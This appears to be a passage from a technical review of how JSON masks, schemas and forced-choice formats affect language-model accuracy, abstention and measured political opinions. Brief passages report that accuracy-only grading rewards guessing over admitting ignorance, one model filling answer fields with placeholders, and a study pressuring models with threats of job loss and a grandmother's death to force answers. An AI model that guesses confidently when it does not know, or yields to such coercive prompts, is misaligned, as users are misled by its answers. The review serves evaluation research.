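The schema probably matters too, but Verma's chapter doesn't include it. It must have allowed some written reasoning, because a model the size of Qwen3-8B could hardly get 93.9% on multi-step problems by writing only a number. Llama may have written less reasoning under the mask. Comparing the lengths of its reasoning with and without the mask would test this.

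### Base models and instruction-trained models

Schall and de Melo tested eleven open models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, to see whether training a model to follow instructions changes how it responds to constraints. The table shows scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, for the five model families with both a base and an instruction-trained version.

| Family | Base, free | Base, JSON | Instruction-trained, free | Instruction-trained, JSON |
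|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |

Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models and often hurt instruction-trained models. The table supports the claim about instruction-trained models, since all five lost accuracy. The evidence for base models is weaker, because only two of the five gained accuracy and OLMo lost 34 points. On a test of following instructions, also only two of the five base models did better with JSON.

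The scoring rule also favored free text. An answer counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in its 64 tokens, so a model that copied a long stretch of the passage had a good chance of including it. A short JSON field has less room for copied text. Some of the losses in the table may therefore reflect shorter answers rather than worse reading.

A second experiment kept the mask but used a prompt written for free text that did not mention JSON. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 4.6% for Mistral's base model and from 53.3% to 4.8% for DeepSeek's. Most instruction-trained models lost only a few points or none, and Phi-3 rose from 63.2% to 70.0%. A base model continues the pattern set by the prompt, so a mask that imposes a different pattern leaves only continuations to which the model assigns very low probability. The prompt and its examples should therefore show the format that the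 mask enforces.

Accuracy changed less on multiple-choice questions. With a JSON prefix, nine of the eleven models scored lower on MMLU, usually by no more than two points, but the instruction-trained Llama 3 lost 13 and Phi-3 lost 12. Gemini's improvement on medical diagnosis therefore doesn't extend to every task with fixed choices.

### Small models, long schemas and short limits

If formatting competes with reasoning for capacity, small models should lose the most accuracy. Ray's main test found losses in models with fewer than two billion parameters, and the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-3B also fell from 39.0% to 23.7% when a mask enforced an answer-only schema. But SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved, so size alone doesn't predict the result. Testing with an answer-only schema also can't show whether a loss comes from the formatting or from leaving the model no space to write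 out its reasoning.

Fan separated these effects more carefully, although without token-level masking. Fan gave models the same 100 hard problems with a short prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a detailed prompt asking for an analysis in prose, and a prompt asking for the same analysis in a long JSON structure. The table shows the average share of correct answers over three runs.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
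|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by 8 to 9 points, and the JSON format lowered them by another 28 and 19 points, respectively. Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation, because 49% of its JSON answers reached the 2,048-token generation cap. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens brought its score back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini's answers never reached the cap, and raising it barely helped, so truncation can't explain its loss.

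Schema length also made a large difference. Haiku scored 90.3% with a JSON object that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, slightly more than with free text in the same set of runs. It scored 55.3% with the long schema, which had separate fields for known values, approach, steps and verification. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, probably because they used simple schemas and a cap of 8,192 tokens.

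Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow a format without losing accuracy. The evidence from Sonnet is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan repeated the long-schema test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's side. That is possible, but the earlier and later results for Sonnet still support opposite conclusions.

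### Letting the model reason first

Nearly all the proposed remedies let the model finish reasoning before it answers. The simplest is to put a reasoning field before the answer field, as in the schema for the review classifier.

Adding a reasoning field has had mixed results. In a smaller experiment by Ray with four models, it raised the share of correct answers from 26.8% to 36.5%. When Schall and de Melo added one for SQuAD, every model's score fell, and Phi-3's dropped from 63.2% to 36.8%. But the explanation and the answer now had to fit within their 64-token limit, so many outputs probably ended before the answer was complete.

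A reasoning field also gives the model room to reason but doesn't ensure that the model uses that room. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens under the JSON mask and got 9.8% of answers right. When it could reason outside the JSON, it averaged 157 tokens and got 65.2% right.

*CRANE* lets the model reason freely and constrains only its answer, by adding rules to the grammar that permit reasoning text. It scored up to 10 percentage points higher than both fully constrained and unconstrained generation on GSM-Symbolic and FOLIO, two tests of symbolic reasoning.

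The other method, InWriting, comes from an earlier paper that shares several authors with Nguyen and colleagues' study. The model writes freely until it is about to produce the end-of-text token. The software then applies the mask, and the model has to add its answer in JSON. Because the trigger is a special token, a colon or line break in the reasoning can't set it off, as one could if the trigger were a stop string. The final answer adds fewer than 15 tokens.

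The remaining approach uses two calls. The model first writes an unconstrained answer or draft, then a model rewrites it in the required format. Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Avinash Reddy and others proposed in 2026, keeps the draft in context while generating the final answer under a mask. Once the draft contains an answer, the most likely continuation is usually to copy it, so the mask removes little probability.

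Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these designs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each design used a mask and a rule on the form of the answer.

| Model | GSM8K: reasoning field | GSM8K: two calls | GSM8K: InWriting | Last letters: reasoning field | Last letters: two calls | Last letters: InWriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 2.0 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
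| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 0.2 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 92.8 |

InWriting was best or tied for best on GSM8K for all five models, though the reasoning field came close for some. On the last-letter task, the reasoning field failed almost completely for Llama 3 8B and SmolLM3-3B but did best for Qwen3-8B, so no design was best in every case. The reported accuracy for two calls may be slightly too high, because a larger model, Qwen3-32B, did the second step and could have corrected some mistakes.

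Lee and colleagues tested a two-call method on a wider range of tasks, with the same model answering freely in the first call and formatting the answer in the second. Compared with formatting in a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. Some models also scored higher than they did with free-form answers alone. The second prompt repeated the question along with the first answer, which gave the model another chance to solve the problem, and the comparison doesn't separate this benefit from that of delaying the format. The method also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

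Switching on a model's own reasoning mode helped about as often, with 43 significant improvements, but it also lowered accuracy in 11 combinations, mostly on logic puzzles. It removed most of the loss on the reasoning tasks, even though the prompt still asked for the format from the start. On writing tasks, it did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

For a program that runs an open-weight model, InWriting offers the best balance of accuracy and cost in these tests, but it requires software that can switch the mask on partway through an answer. Using two calls works with any model or provider. Adding a reasoning field requires only a change to the schema, but the programmer should check that the model fills it with actual reasoning.

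### Newer and larger models

Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, and on average all three scored slightly higher than in free form. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON raised average scores by 1.6 points for Haiku and 4.3 for Grok. The companies don't publish how they train these models, so it is unknown whether the difference comes from practice with structured output or from general ability.

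A model that performs well with JSON may still fail with another format. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free form and slightly more with enforced JSON, but only 29.5% when the mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Asking for XML without the mask lowered its score by only 2.7 points, so the mask clearly caused most of the drop. GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

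Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these experiments, on 133 AIME problems. It solved 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. On GPQA Diamond, its score was 4.0 points lower in JSON. Neither loss is statistically significant. Combining the two tests gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan decided to combine them only after seeing the data. With extended thinking, Opus solved 94.7% of the AIME problems in JSON.

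None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The effect should be small where a model reasons before it answers and the provider constrains only the final answer, as Anthropic does, because most of the reasoning is done before the constraint applies. The risk to accuracy is greater when a program switches reasoning off to save time, forces a function call, or uses a long schema or an uncommon format. A programmer in that position can run the same questions in free form, with the format requested, and with the format enforced. Comparing the first two runs shows how requesting the format affects accuracy, and comparing the last two shows the further effect of enforcing it, as long as all three are scored with the same answer extractor, one that tolerates differences in format.

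## Refusals, uncertainty and opinions under forced choice

Comparing accuracy with and without a constraint makes sense only if the model should answer the question. Sometimes it shouldn't, because the question has no answer, the model doesn't know the answer, or the question asks for an opinion that the developer trained the model not to give. If the permitted answer set has no entry such as "I don't know" or "none of these", the model faces a forced choice, in which it must pick a listed answer and can't qualify it.

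If a bug leaves the hotel classifier's review field empty, a model that could write freely would probably point this out. Under the mask, however, it returns one of the three labels, and the record looks the same as one for a real review.

### Refusals that a score hides

Wang and colleagues also counted refusals when they compared letter scores with written answers. Llama 2 7B refused to answer 51.4% of the survey questions on public issues. The rate fell with model size, to under 10% for the 70B version. It also generally fell when the prompt included a stricter instruction to answer with a letter, so a prompt can suppress refusals even without a mask.

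Llama 2 7B also refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, which has an answer key, so its written answers scored zero. Letter scoring gave it a much higher score because that method counts the most probable of the four letters as the answer, even when the model would refuse in writing. In their follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues found no letter bias in the written answers to these questions, but only because the model never picked a letter.

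### The arithmetic of guessing

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40 + 60/4 = 55%. If $s$ is the score and $k$ the number of options, the standard correction for chance is

$$\frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The correction gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40 here, the share the model knew. It assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all the options. The table shows the results for four hypothetical models that all know 40% of the answers but treat the other questions differently.

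| Behavior on the other 60% | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 55% | 40% |
| Rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two | 70% | 60% |
| Is sure of a wrong answer on 20%, guesses on 40% | 50% | 33% |
| Declines to answer | 40% | 20% |

A preference for one letter does no harm here if the correct answers are spread evenly, because always choosing A also gets a quarter of them right. Luck matters more on short tests. With 100 questions, the 60 guesses give the score a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which the correction raises to 4.5.

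In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain by ruling out options. They took five questions about the same passage, pooled all 20 options into one list and had the model assign an answer to each question. An option that was easy to dismiss for one question was now mixed with plausible answers to the others. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 70.4% to 46.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 95.5% to 92.3%.

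If correct answers came only from knowledge or random guessing, correcting for chance would give the same score in both formats. Gemini's corrected scores are nearly the same, at 94% and 92%. Qwen2.5-7B scores 61% with four options and 44% with the pool, so its four-option score still includes a good deal of credit for ruling out wrong answers, even after the usual correction. Every text model did at least as well with a pool of answers to unrelated questions as on the original questions, so the length of the list doesn't explain the difference.

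### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The paper reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's grading scale may rank that response below an answer with factual errors. The paper argues that optimizing models for such scores teaches them to guess.

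Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, the deduction for a wrong answer has to be 3 points. Some human exams have used smaller deductions. With four options, a deduction of one third of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. The model in the first row of the table above would get 55 − 45/3 = 40, the same as its corrected score. Under this correction for chance, a model with even a slight hunch still scores higher on average by answering than by declining.

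A 2026 article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much guessing can affect a model's ranking. The experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
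| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told always to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model in the first comparison and the worse one in the second. The instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the added answers were right. A permitted answer set with no way to decline has a similar effect, although lucky guesses are more common when the list is short.

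Stating the deduction for wrong answers helped only partly. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the deduction grew. But when it was 3 or 9 points, they still gave so many wrong answers that their total scores were negative, lower than if they had declined every question.

### Adding a way to decline

The obvious fix is to add "none of these" or "I don't know" to the list. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested whether models use such an option when they should. They took 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, removed the correct option from each and told the models to write ABSTAIN if no listed option was valid. They also asked the models to reason before answering and told them that a correct answer scored 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.

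| Model | Correct with all options present | Wrong pick after removal | Wrong pick on questions it had solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column is the most informative because it covers problems that Claude Sonnet 5 could reliably solve. When the right option was missing, the model chose a wrong one for almost a fifth of them. A few of these choices may be defensible, since Kim and Jung acknowledge that some remaining options may be arguably correct.

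The wording of the instructions affected the rate of wrong picks far more than the scoring did. With these points, an option is worth choosing if it has more than a 20% chance of being right, which could encourage guessing. But when Kim and Jung changed the deduction to half a point or to two points, which moves that threshold to 11% or 33%, GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong picks stayed at about 13%. When the prompt gave the scoring but didn't mention that all options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option for 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt did mention it.

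A model that always abstained would get a perfect result on this test, so it is also necessary to measure how often models abstain when they should answer. Eltahir and colleagues did this on QuALITY by deleting the answers to two of every five questions. The instructions for the pooled format allowed the model to assign "none" to a question, and the ordinary multiple-choice format included "none of these" as an option. All models answered without reasoning first.

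| Model | Answered an unanswerable question: pool | Answered an unanswerable question: printed option | Declined an answerable question: pool | Declined an answerable question: printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
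| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

Qwen3-32B almost never chose "none" when only the instructions mentioned it. When "none" was printed as an option, the model declined about half of the unanswerable questions, but also a tenth of those it should have answered. The two formats also differ in the number of options, so printing "none" may not explain the whole difference. It is still safer for programmers to include "none" in the list of options and to measure both how often the model answers unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones.

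A model that declines to answer isn't always unsure. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and models chose the new option 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated words had a similar effect. On questions with four lettered options, adding "Unknown" changed little. Anyone who adds "unclear" to a list of two labels could also try a meaningless third label in its place. If the model picks the meaningless label just as often, its "unclear" answers are weak evidence about the input.

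The same doubt applies to letter scoring. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to MMLU questions. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, this changed the answer with the highest-scoring letter on up to nearly 70% of questions, while the written answers changed much less. The three new options received fairly equal shares of the letter scores, which suggests that the models chose among them by chance.

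The wording of the extra option also matters, because "none of the above" describes the listed answers, while "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared the two on questions with several correct answers, using a method that keeps selecting answers until the model picks the extra option. Three small models selected too many answers more often with "I don't know" than with "none of the above", and their share of fully correct selections was one to two percentage points lower.

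### Declining in free text

Removing the list of permitted answers doesn't guarantee that a model will decline when it should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, without restricting their replies. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, but provides only the dose per kilogram and not the dog's weight. Any reply that expressed doubt or pointed out the missing information counted as abstaining.

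Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models given extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in the reasoning text but gave a definite final answer. A program that stores only the final answer loses that doubt, even if it applies no mask. These models are now old. The abstentions were counted by a language model that agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

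However, models can differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified 200 invented microbe species and could answer "NA" for unknown species. They answered "NA" in 66% of cases and assigned the species to a listed group in 33.6%. The rate of such assignments ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, so an abstention option has to be tested on each model.

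### Opinions on the Political Compass

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers can't tell from a score that a forced answer is wrong. They have nonetheless often given models questionnaires written for people. One is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

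In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which told the models to pick one of the test's four answers. The team gave ten models the same propositions and answers without telling them to pick one. Four models never picked an answer, and a fifth did so once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't hold an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

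The team then made the demand increasingly forceful, eventually adding that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 now gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. GPT-4 still gave almost none, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The results of a forced-choice questionnaire therefore depend partly on which models comply.

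Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5's response to "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

Finally, the team had both models write short texts, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in the texts on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. This looks more like a general tendency to agree with statements in questionnaires, or to argue against them in essays, than a set of hidden opinions coming to light. Because the writing prompts also demanded a stance, the experiment doesn't show what the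 models would have written if free to stay neutral.

### Newer models

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each model answered on a five-point scale and in free text. In one experiment, pairs of questions differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" versus "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. In another experiment, starting the question from an assumption that favored one side moved answers by an average of 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 for the contested terms.

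These shifts appeared in both formats, and those from loaded assumptions were particularly strong in free text. Letting a model answer freely therefore doesn't reveal a fixed opinion. The wording changes were less neutral than those Röttger and colleagues made, though, since "illegal" carries a judgment that might reasonably change a careful respondent's answer.

Researchers still disagree about whether forced choice weakens or exaggerates the values they measure. The benchmark paper *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which survey answers were close to random once the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found answers fairly consistent across the two formats. These studies used different models and questions, so their findings may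 all be correct for what they measured.

### What forced choice is good for

The main argument for forced choice is that it produces comparable scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent and practical basis for large-scale comparisons, while admitting that fixed answers can't capture open-ended reasoning. It also cites a finding by Rozado that models lean in the same direction on different political questionnaires.

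Forced choice also takes less computation, since reading one letter requires a single run of the model, whereas a free answer may take hundreds, plus a second model to classify the text. That classifier can introduce its own errors. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how further training changes a model's politics, used the Political Compass partly because it needs no such classifier. The researchers scored the first token and averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options. The method suits their study because they compared models before and after training on the same questions, so a general tendency to agree would affect both results and might largely cancel out.

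Some models hedge so consistently that their free answers give a researcher almost nothing to compare. A forced answer can then reveal a slight leaning, provided the report describes it as slight and states how often the model declined when it was allowed to.

### When a forced answer is stable

A forced answer measures something stable if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. To test an opinion question, a programmer could ask it in five neutral wordings, each with the options in both orders, for ten forced answers, and also collect a few free replies to prompts that don't demand a stance. If nearly all the forced answers fall on one side and the free replies agree, the answer is unlikely to come from the format. If the forced answers change with the order of the options, they mostly reflect a preference for a letter or position. If the forced answers agree with one another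 but the model declines to take a side in the free replies, they show only how the model leans when it has to choose.

A model can appear consistent because it often refuses to answer. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options in survey questions, Llama 2 7B's written answers varied less than its letter scores, as on MMLU. But the model refused about half of the questions, and a refusal stays the same whatever the order of the options. Researchers therefore need to count refusals separately before computing agreement.

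Broad results are more stable than precise ones. The two models Röttger and colleagues tested stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass with all ten wordings, but their exact positions moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. When the models answered in free text, most of the economic answers that changed moved to the right, so it is safest to use even "left-leaning" only to describe how these models fill in this questionnaire.
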